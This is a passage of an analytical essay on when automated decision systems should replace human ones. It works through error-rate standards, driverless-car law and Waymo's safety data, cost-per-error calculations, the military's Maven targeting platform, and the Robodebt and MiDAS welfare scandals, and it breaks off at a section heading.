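| No worse, with a one-point margin | 1,300 | Yes |
| As good as the careful caseworkers | 900 | No |
| Four times better than average | 300 | No |
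| Close to error-free (one in 1,000) | 10 | No |

The right standard depends partly on what the office will do if the machine doesn't meet it. If the office will carry on as before, any standard stricter than "better than average" could lead it to keep the worse of the two options. A stricter standard is easier to defend when the office has a third option, when the evidence for the machine is weak, or when the machine's errors do more harm than the caseworkers'.

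### Comparing the machine with the people it replaces

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that critics often compare government algorithms with an ideal that no agency meets. Governments already run on algorithms, they write, in the sense that human brains and official procedures turn information into decisions by a series of steps. These human algorithms are also complicated, opaque and prone to bias. An agency should therefore ask whether a human or digital algorithm will work better for a particular task, and shouldn't require the digital one to be perfect.

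*Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), a companion chapter by Coglianese and Lai, cites research showing that decisions on US disability claims differ markedly from one official to another and that criminal sentences vary with the defendant's race. It also cites a study suggesting that using an algorithm to choose which factories to inspect could raise the number of water-pollution violators found by as much as 600%. Its examples of the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Challenger disaster are less useful. They show that groups of clever people can decide badly, but Coglianese and Lai admit that AI might not have prevented either.

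Evidence that people make mistakes doesn't show that a particular machine makes fewer, and Coglianese and Lai don't claim that it does. They want agencies to decide case by case and to adopt a machine only if it would bring "demonstrable improvements over the status quo". Whoever proposes the change must therefore prove the improvement, which they can't do if the office has never measured its own error rate.

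Coglianese and Lai also set two preconditions in *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, published in The Regulatory Review. The agency must be able to state its goal precisely, and it must have relevant, up-to-date data. The algorithm that chose American patients for extra care failed the first, because it predicted their costs instead of their needs. The claims office would do better to automate a rule like "income below a fixed amount" than one like "good reason for missing an appointment". They add that the agency should plan for accountability, buy from contractors carefully and let the public take part in design and oversight.

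One objection is that the status quo may be a low standard. If a government has underfunded its claims office for years, almost any machine will be an improvement. The office may also have better options. For instance, replacing a two-signature requirement with a review of refusals might prevent more errors than the machine would. Being better than the status quo is therefore a weaker reason to buy the machine than it sounds, and the office should compare the machine with the best alternative it could realistically adopt.

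Coglianese and Lai could reply that agencies seldom reform themselves, and that people keep getting wrong decisions while agencies wait for a better human chain. This is sometimes true, and someone judging a proposal can check whether managers have a costed plan to reorganise the human chain. If they do, the machine should have to beat that plan. If nobody has proposed one in ten years, the status quo is probably the realistic alternative. Even then, a machine that discriminates less than the existing staff may still break the law.

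Another objection is that machines make different kinds of mistakes from people. In December 2025, the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about twenty cases. Few competent drivers would make that mistake repeatedly, yet Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

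A strange mistake doesn't make the resulting injury any worse, but it is harder for other people to guard against and suggests that the developer's tests missed something. It is therefore a good reason to trust the measured error rate less and to ask for a wider margin until the company has fixed the fault. Koopman and Widen go further in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), arguing that less total harm isn't enough if a car drives negligently or moves risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians.

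People may also find it harder to contest a machine's errors. In the earlier example, the caseworker wrongly refused 800 claimants, and 300 of them won on appeal, leaving 500. The machine wrongly refuses only 720, but if claimants can't tell why it refused them and overturn only 20% of those refusals, 576 remain. The machine leaves fewer than the caseworker only if appeals overturn more than 220 of its 720 wrongful refusals, or about 31%.

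Coglianese and Lai are right that human reasoning is opaque too, and a caseworker's stated reason may not be her real one. But if she writes that a payslip was missing, the claimant can send it. This objection would mostly not apply to a machine that gave equally specific reasons. The office can test whether it still applies by measuring how many wrongful refusals remain after appeal, as well as how many the machine makes.

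### What the law requires

British ministers considered several of these standards for driverless cars. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, put forward three: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, and safer overall than the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest.

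Parliament combined two standards. Under section 2 of the Act, the government must write principles meant to ensure that the safety of automated vehicles will be "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The second standard matters because a safe car could still make the roads more dangerous, for example if other drivers reacted badly to it.

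The Department for Transport's draft principles of June 2026 set the minimum safety standard for driverless cars as "equivalent to" that of careful and competent human drivers. The department argues that a higher standard would delay the benefits of the cars, and that nobody has defined what it would mean. The draft has no numerical target. There are too few driverless cars on British roads to show, say, a 50% reduction in collisions, and nobody could have that evidence before authorising the first ones. Officials will instead look at how a car behaves, such as how well it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law and deals with cyclists.

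This is practical, but it relies on the department's assumption that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. A driving test works reasonably well for people because someone who can handle forty minutes of ordinary traffic can usually handle a stopped school bus as well. That inference is much less reliable for a machine, so much of the evidence that the cars are safe will have to come from the annual monitoring that the Act requires.

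None of this yet governs who may run a driverless car in Britain. In August 2026, the official text of the Act still marked section 2 as not in force. The consultation on the draft closed in September, and the government plans to put the principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis opened in May. Popa (2026) reported in September that nobody had used it, in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. The London service runs under ordinary minicab licences, which require a human driver.

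A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted a similar standard in June 2026. Automated driving systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must keep reporting on the cars' performance after selling them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month later, while the British department expected them to take effect in early 2027.

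*Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of Germany's Ethics Commission, set a lower bar. It considered licensing automated systems justified only if they promise at least to reduce harm compared with human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. A summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, goes much further and calls automated driving "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents. A small reduction in accidents might be enough to justify letting a company sell a car but not enough to justify making anyone use it, and the commission itself had doubts about forcing people to. Its rules were advice to the transport minister and had no legal force of their own.

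Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, contains the current rules for US federal agencies. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. If the claims office were a federal agency, its machine would be presumed high-impact, whether or not a person signed the decisions. The office would have to test the machine, assess its impact, monitor it and offer human review or an appeal where appropriate.

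The impact assessment must state the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". Coglianese and Lai propose a similar comparison, but they also require the machine to be an improvement. The memorandum sets no error rate that the machine must beat, and an agency can count lower costs or better customer service as the benefit. An agency could therefore document that a machine is cheaper but slightly less accurate, and still comply.

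Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the systems. Compliance has been patchy. A Treasury watchdog examined five high-impact systems at the IRS and found that two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance. The Department of Homeland Security published its updated inventory three months late and moved a few systems out of the high-impact category, one without giving a reason, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

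People can disagree about which AI systems count as high-impact. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). An agency can defend this on the grounds that a person makes the decision and the AI only helps, unless recruiters nearly always follow the AI's advice.

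### What the record of driverless cars shows

Driverless taxis are the best-measured case of a machine replacing people at a dangerous task. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, had driven 271.3 million miles in five US metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have been in about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance in the same places. Its cars were in about 183, or 82% fewer, including crashes that other drivers caused. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, the figures were about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo, a reduction of 95%.

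The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo's researchers kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, which excludes motorways. They then gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. They also counted each vehicle in a crash separately. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the total mileage of all vehicles would have made human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

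People don't report every crash to the police, but Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal government. Waymo therefore raised the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that a federal study estimated go unreported. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's 0.67 is still 74% lower. The serious-injury comparison doesn't include this adjustment.

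Other differences are harder to remove. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and neither side's figures include much snow. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but this explains little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Remote staff can also help when the software has trouble with a situation, so the figures measure an automated system with human support.

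Outsiders have mostly questioned how far the results extend. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are rare. Waymo's staff also wrote much of the peer-reviewed research behind the comparison, although the company publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis. The Department for Transport warns that other companies' cars may not perform as well. These are good reasons not to assume the same safety record in a snowy country or from another manufacturer, but they give little reason to doubt that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes where they already drive.

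That is enough to meet the German commission's standard for injuries. Whether the cars match careful and competent drivers is harder to say, because nobody records how many miles careful people drive. But it is possible to work out how bad the careless drivers would have to be. Suppose they drive 10% of the miles. If they have a share *s* of the injury crashes, the careful drivers' crash rate, relative to the average, is

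(1 − *s*)/0.9.

Waymo's rate is 18% of the average. Careful drivers would match that only if *s* were about 84%, which is implausible, particularly as careful drivers also have crashes when careless ones run into them. So Waymo probably meets the careful-driver standard on injuries too, although the school bus cases show that a car can have an excellent crash record and still break a rule that every careful driver follows.

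Whether Waymo is "several times better" depends on the city.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10.0 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 8.0 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 6.3 |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.9 |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 5.6 |

Waymo's crash rate is only slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the benchmark rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco. A regulator who required cars to be four times safer than people would approve Waymo in San Francisco and reject it in Phoenix, where its cars crash less. Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies by type of crash, with 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

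Nobody can yet show from mileage alone how the cars compare on deaths, as Waymo acknowledges. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The fleet must therefore drive about 3/*r* miles without a death before we can be 95% confident that its rate is below *r*. The American road death rate is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need 250 million miles without a death to show that it is better than average, and a billion to show that it is four times better. A single death raises the first figure to about 395 million. In January 2025, a person died in San Francisco when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo.

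There is useful indirect evidence, however. The 3 serious crashes include any fatal ones, so the cars were in at most about 3 fatal crashes, which is roughly the number of deaths to expect from average drivers over that distance. Waymo also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The cars are probably safer than average on deaths too, but a regulator who requires direct proof will have to wait.

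On any version of these figures, the cars are far from error-free, since 183 injury crashes remain. Waymo argues against waiting for perfection, citing a model by the research organisation RAND in which releasing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

### How much safer people want machines to be

People expect machines to be safer than human operators. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging human drivers and others judging self-driving cars. To be equally acceptable, the self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. Half the respondents found the risk broadly acceptable only when it was about a hundredth of the current risk on the roads.

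*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants, of why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. The studies found that people distrust algorithms and that most drivers think they are better than average. Drivers who believe this will not be impressed by a car that is safer than the average driver.

Some drivers have good reason to refuse an automated car that is safer than the average driver. If careless drivers cover 10% of the miles and have half the crashes, careful drivers crash at only 56% of the average rate per mile. A car that crashes 20% less than average would raise a careful driver's risk by 44%, though it would reduce total crashes if everyone switched. A regulator could reasonably allow such a car on the road without expecting careful drivers to buy it.

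Some demands that a machine meet a higher standard than people rest on a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, with a bonus for accuracy. People who had watched the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. Choosing the person lowered their expected bonus. People are therefore likely to resist a machine that makes errors in public, but their resistance doesn't justify holding it to a higher standard.

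The aversion is not universal, either. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that ordinary people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters gave it less, which made them less accurate. People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. In the recruitment trial in the Philippines, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, although a bad interview does much less harm than a car crash.

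The wording of a standard changes how people react to it. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes six workshops that the British government held on the subject. Participants gave moderate support to a standard of "careful and competent" driving, and more once they understood that it required better driving than the average driver's. A study by the consultancy DG Cities found that promising more than careful and competent driving could raise support significantly. These findings help a government that wants people to accept driverless cars, but they don't show how safe the cars should be, because the name of the standard doesn't change the risk to a pedestrian.

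Public attitudes count towards justification when they concern something other than the error rate. A cyclist beside a driverless taxi can fairly ask for more protection than its passenger, because the passenger chose to get in and the cyclist never agreed to the risk. Benefit claimants have no choice either, since they have no other office to go to. If they dislike the machine because they can't challenge it, the office should treat that as a fault in the system, but if they think it makes more mistakes than the caseworker, the office should publish the figures.

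Giving people some control may reduce resistance. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An office could let caseworkers adjust the machine's decisions for the same reason, provided their changes remove more errors than they add.

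## Counting cost, speed and convenience

An automated system that makes slightly more mistakes than the people it replaces can still be an improvement if it saves enough money or time. To judge whether it does, an office has to put a monetary value on a mistake and find out who bears the loss.

Some savings are real. A claimant who waits two weeks for a decision instead of ten is less likely to fall behind on the rent. Caseworkers who no longer handle easy claims can spend longer on hard ones, and money that an office doesn't spend on clerks can go to claimants or back to taxpayers. But an office can save money by making other people do its work. If it closes its telephone line, it saves salaries, but claimants spend hours queueing at a counter or working out what a letter means, and those hours don't appear in its budget.

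### Putting a price on an error

Let *N* be the number of decisions an organisation makes in a year, *e* the share it gets wrong, *L* the average loss from an error and *c* the cost of making one decision. Then

total loss = *N*(*eL* + *c*).

Suppose a caseworker's decision costs $60, and a supplier offers a bargain machine that costs $2 a decision but gets 14% of claims wrong, compared with her 12%. The machine causes less total loss if

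0.14*L* + 2 < 0.12*L* + 60,

so *L* must be below $2,900. The number of claims cancels out, because both would decide the same ones. Over 10,000 claims, the office would save $580,000 and make 200 more errors, which is $2,900 for each extra error.

*L* has to include what claimants lose. Suppose an error costs the office $200 in extra paperwork and costs the claimant $4,000 in debt, late fees and hardship. If the office counts only its own $200, the machine seems to save $54 a claim, or $540,000 a year. But the 200 extra errors cost claimants $800,000, so the change does $260,000 more harm than good. The office would reject the machine if it had to compensate every victim in full, but in practice it pays only those who appeal and win.

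Wrongly refusing a $5,000 claim does harm overall, even though the office keeps the money the claimant loses, because $5,000 matters far more to someone facing eviction than to a government. Recording every refusal as a saving is also dangerous, because the office will then look more efficient the more people it wrongly refuses.

If the machine's speed shortened the queue and the average claimant valued that at $100, its advantage would rise from $58 to $158 a claim, and the office could accept the machine as long as an error cost less than $7,900. Claimants would gain from the shorter queue and also bear the risk of errors, which makes this trade easier to defend than one in which the office keeps the gain.

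The machine in the running example, which errs on 10% of claims, is cheaper and more accurate than one caseworker. The better human chains make fewer errors than the machine but cost much more. The yearly figures below are based on $60 for each reading of a claim and $2 for each machine decision.

| Who decides | Cost | Errors | Extra cost per error avoided, compared with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
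| The machine | $20,000 | 1,000 | – |
| One caseworker | $600,000 | 1,200 | (more errors) |
| Review-of-refusals chain | $744,000 | 800 | $3,620 |
| Two caseworkers, with a third if they disagree | $1,324,800 | 432 | about $2,300 |

The three-person chain is the most expensive, but it is better value than reviewing refusals. The office should pay for it if an error costs $2,500, but buy the machine if an error costs $2,000. These figures treat both kinds of error as equally harmful and assume that caseworkers err independently. If their mistakes are correlated, avoiding each error will cost more.

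The office can use the same calculation to decide what to do with staff whom the machine frees. If the machine takes over easy claims that used a third of the caseworkers' time, the office can cut staff and save $200,000 a year, or keep everyone and give the hard claims more attention. In the earlier example, extra attention reduced the year's errors from 1,140 to 900. Cutting staff would therefore save about $833 for each additional error, which is too little to justify the cut if a typical error costs a claimant a month's rent.

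### More decisions, more errors

The number of decisions usually changes when they become cheaper and faster. On the claims office's 10,000 claims, caseworkers make 1,200 errors and the machine with a 10% error rate makes 1,000. If a simpler online form raises the number of claims above 12,000, the machine will make more errors than the caseworkers did, despite its lower error rate. Because of this volume effect, total errors rise whenever volume grows by a factor greater than the old error rate divided by the new one, which here is 1.2.

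A rise in recorded errors can still be a good result. Suppose 2,000 people who were put off by the old form now apply, and 1,600 of them are eligible. The machine correctly pays 1,456 of the eligible people, wrongly refuses the other 144, and wrongly pays 56 people who aren't eligible. The office therefore records 200 more errors. But all 1,600 eligible people were getting nothing before, and the office didn't count them as errors because they never applied.

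To allow for this, the office needs one more quantity, the value *V* of a correct decision. An extra decision is worth making if

(1 − *e*)*V* > *eL* + *c*.

For benefit claims, *V* is usually high because the claimant wants a decision. A high *V* is much less certain when the organisation starts the case itself, as with a fraud investigation or an airstrike. The person targeted gains nothing even from a correct decision, and a wrong one harms somebody whom a slower organisation would have left alone. Making more decisions of this kind is good only if they benefit other people enough, and an organisation can't establish that by counting decisions.

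The extra cases also tend to be weaker, because a busy organisation deals with the strongest ones first. Suppose a fraud team investigates its 1,000 most suspicious cases, half of which involve real overpayments, and wrongly accuses 14% of the innocent people it investigates. That makes 70 false accusations. With software, the team investigates 10,000 cases, of which only 1,000 involve overpayments. At the same 14% rate, it makes 1,260 false accusations, eighteen times as many as before, while the number of real overpayments to find has only doubled.

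### Twenty people doing the work of two thousand

The US military's Maven targeting platform is the best-documented case of an organisation automating for speed. In exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that many consider the most efficient in US military history. Probasco reports that the Corps did this with about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell. In the Corps's first exercise with Maven, in 2020, passing one target from the software to a missile unit took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than a minute, according to a general quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

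These figures measure output, and the general who championed the project judged it by how efficient targeting was. The comparison with 2003 is between an exercise and a war. None of the figures shows how many of the targets were correct, and in tests Maven recognised objects less reliably than human analysts did, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*.

Faster decisions need not be more careless, however. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. It quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, as saying that before such software, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If a target used to take 100 minutes and software cut data collection from 97 minutes to 2, an analyst could still spend 3 minutes analysing each target and finish 20 times as many. Alternatively, the analyst could spend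 8 minutes analysing each target and finish ten times as many.

The value of the added speed then depends on how commanders use the time they save. At 30 approvals an hour, the officer had two minutes for each target, and at 80 he had 45 seconds. Losing those 75 seconds did not matter if he had spent them switching between screens, but it did if he had used some of them to consider whether the building was still a barracks. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared that work, each deciding alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

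Maven had its largest known use in the 2026 war with Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. The total passed 2,000 within 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*) and 13,000 within 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), an average of about 340 a day. The first day was much busier, probably because planners had prepared many of those targets before the war.

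Striking 1,000 targets in a day takes many aircraft and missiles as well as software, and Manson, who has written a history of Maven, told Democracy Now! that the first day's total was not exclusively due to AI. But if the tenfold figure is even roughly right, the share of strikes that hit the wrong place would have to fall by about 90% to keep the number of such strikes constant. The Pentagon has published no error rate that would show whether the share fell that much, and the first day's strikes included the one on the girls' school in Minab.

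Defenders of the system could answer that these extra decisions were valuable because destroying a missile launcher early prevents the deaths it could cause later. In Klare's account, US military officials see Maven's speed as an advantage because it lets them disable Iranian forces quickly and stop them from rebuilding.

This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what the strikes achieved. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Bateman recalls that the Pentagon has put too much faith in numbers before, when it took body counts as a sign that it was winning. Manson adds that an army can hit targets very quickly and still misjudge its enemy's will to fight.

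Other uses of the same technology are easier to welcome because people can usually correct mistakes such as sending shells to the wrong battery. According to Terrill, the Marines now file routine situation reports through Maven instead of by hand. CSET, the research centre that published Probasco's study, suggests that similar tools could speed up ammunition resupply and shorten the 72 hours that planners take to prepare a day's air missions.

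### Strikes and deaths in Somalia

Somalia provides early evidence of what happened to civilians after Maven arrived. US special operations forces there received its image-recognition software in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the two years before and after, using records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts.

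| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and the other 19 to the increase in deaths per strike. To keep deaths at 25, the military would have had to cut deaths per strike to 58% below the old rate.

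The rise in the number of strikes is too large to be due to chance. The rise in harm per strike is less certain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with so few, an increase to one in five could easily be chance.

Neither increase can be attributed to the software, because the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Before that, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those conditions and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules alone would produce more strikes, and more strikes that harm civilians, as would a fast but error-prone targeting system.

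The "before" period wasn't stable either. President Obama had already widened the authority to strike in 2016, although the military still had to confirm a target's identity and protect bystanders, according to The War Horse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and only later came to see some value in it. Some of the strikes counted in the "after" period were therefore probably carried out without any help from Maven.

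A more recent surge shows that a rule change alone can greatly increase the number of strikes. US forces carried out 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, nearly double the previous annual record, after the defence secretary dropped a requirement for White House approval. A spokeswoman for US Africa Command linked the increase directly to that change, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026).

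Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and fairly concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This leaves open whether Maven increased harm, but it undercuts the use of these years as proof that AI makes war more precise. A list of which strikes used the software would help settle the matter, but the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Even the civilian death toll is in dispute. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty had linked US strikes to 14 deaths when the government's count was zero.

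Better detection can increase the number of decisions. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the strike hit civilians who would not have been attacked if Maven had also missed the vehicle.

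### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an office counts its errors as savings. Unemployment and student benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings for much longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015, the welfare agency spread those earnings evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what people had reported. When the average was higher, it demanded money back.

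Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claims benefits for six months without a job. She truthfully reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. The software averages her income to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. The arithmetic is correct, but an annual average doesn't show what she earned in the fortnights when she claimed benefits.

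Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked the 20,000 or so most suspicious of about 300,000 mismatches, and they could ask employers for payslips. The new scheme dropped most of that work and told recipients to prove they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. At its peak, it sent about as many letters in a week as staff had previously handled in a year. This made each decision much cheaper for the agency, partly because recipients now had to gather the evidence.

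Ministers had a real problem, since some people had been overpaid and the manual checks missed many of them. But in early 2017, the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received an initial letter owed nothing. That figure understates the error rate, because people who couldn't find old payslips were given debts whether or not they owed anything.

In 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. It later refunded or cancelled about A$1.76 billion of debts raised against more than 430,000 people, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It also found that the scheme, which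 officials had forecast would save about A$4.8 billion, left the government about A$565 million worse off.

### MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that cost about $47 million. The agency cut roughly a third of its staff around the same time. MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It also spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest could look like a fraudster.

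The system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that he no longer checked. If he didn't reply within ten days, or gave the wrong kind of answer, it found him guilty of fraud. The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and could take the money from his wages and tax refunds. A claimant who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

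The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 that the system had made without human involvement, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. This suggests that even hurried human checks removed a lot of errors but were far from sufficient. The comparison between people and the machine is imperfect, because staff were working on cases that MiDAS had flagged, and those cases may have differed from the ones it decided alone.

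The penalties also gave the agency a financial reason not to check its accusations closely, because it collected money from false ones that nobody contested. Its penalty fund grew many times over while the system was running. The state later refunded about $21 million. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state settled their case for $20 million. The refunds could not undo the bankruptcies that some claimants had gone through by then.

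In both schemes, the cost per decision fell, but the error rate and the number of decisions rose, and people outside the agency bore most of the losses from errors. Including claimants' losses in the formula, or checking a few hundred cases by hand, would have revealed the danger before launch.

### Rules that are good enough

The same issue arises in work that produces few decisions, each with very large effects. *Government by AI?* (ProPublica, 2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to draft federal regulations. According to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained, the department's general counsel told staff that they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said. He wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce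 a first version.

Federal rules can take years to write. If a new braking standard would save ten lives a year, each year of drafting means ten more deaths. A quick automated first draft that experts check carefully could be a real gain.

Drafting a transport rule costs little compared with the damage a bad one can do. Suppose faster drafting saves $200,000 in staff time, and a serious flaw would cost the public $100 million. The saving then justifies an increase of at most 0.2 percentage points in the chance of such a flaw. Nobody could measure a difference that small from a handful of rules, so the department would have to rely on careful review of each draft, which is the slow part. People commenting on the proposed rule may find a flaw that officials missed, or judges may later strike the rule down, but they would then be doing the checking that the department skipped to save money.

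## Finding out what else the human chain was doing

The claims office pays $60 for a caseworker to read a claim, and she does more than approve or refuse it. She also telephones people who forgot to enclose a payslip, notices that an employer on the form went bankrupt last year, and explains a refusal to the applicant. Her error rate doesn't measure any of this work, so an office that compares only error rates can replace her without knowing which tasks it has stopped doing.

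### Work that the error rate leaves out

Collecting facts from the claimant is easy to overlook, because a successful phone call leaves little trace except a complete file. Suppose 600 of the office's 8,000 eligible claims arrive each year with a document missing, and the caseworker gets it by phone. The supplier tests the machine on archived files, which are complete because she called. In that test, the machine wrongly refuses 54 of the 600, the same 9% as for other eligible claims. Once it replaces her, nobody calls, and it refuses all 600. Wrongful refusals rise from 720 to 1,266 and total errors from 1,000 to 1,546, compared with her 1,200. About 220 such files would be enough to bring the machine's total errors up to hers.

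The office could keep this function by having a clerk call all 600 people. At $30 a call, this would cost $18,000 a year, about 3% of the $580,000 that the machine saves.

Caseworkers also notice when a record is out of date, sometimes because they live in the same town as the claimant. Software can compare records much faster, but only if someone has connected it to them.

The people in a decision chain also give reasons and hear objections. This helps them correct individual errors and notice faults the office would otherwise miss. If thirty people ring in a week to complain that the office has counted a child's disability allowance as income, a supervisor will suspect that somebody has misread a rule. If the complaints go to an inbox nobody reads, the office will keep making the mistake.

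People can refuse an order they think is improper, or at least protest, so a policy that needs hundreds of people to carry it out is more likely to meet resistance than one that needs only a software update. But an organisation shouldn't rely too heavily on its staff to block a bad policy. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Australia's welfare agency, warned her superiors that the Robodebt scheme was raising false debts, and they didn't stop it.

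Somebody also has to answer for the result. It is fair to blame a supervisor for a decision she signed only if she had enough time and information to judge it and the power to stop it.

New caseworkers learn on the easy claims, which are usually the first to be automated. If the office automates them, in ten years it may have nobody who can decide a hard claim or hear an appeal. People who already have these skills may lose them much sooner. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI to spot growths. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole fall.

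### The school in Minab

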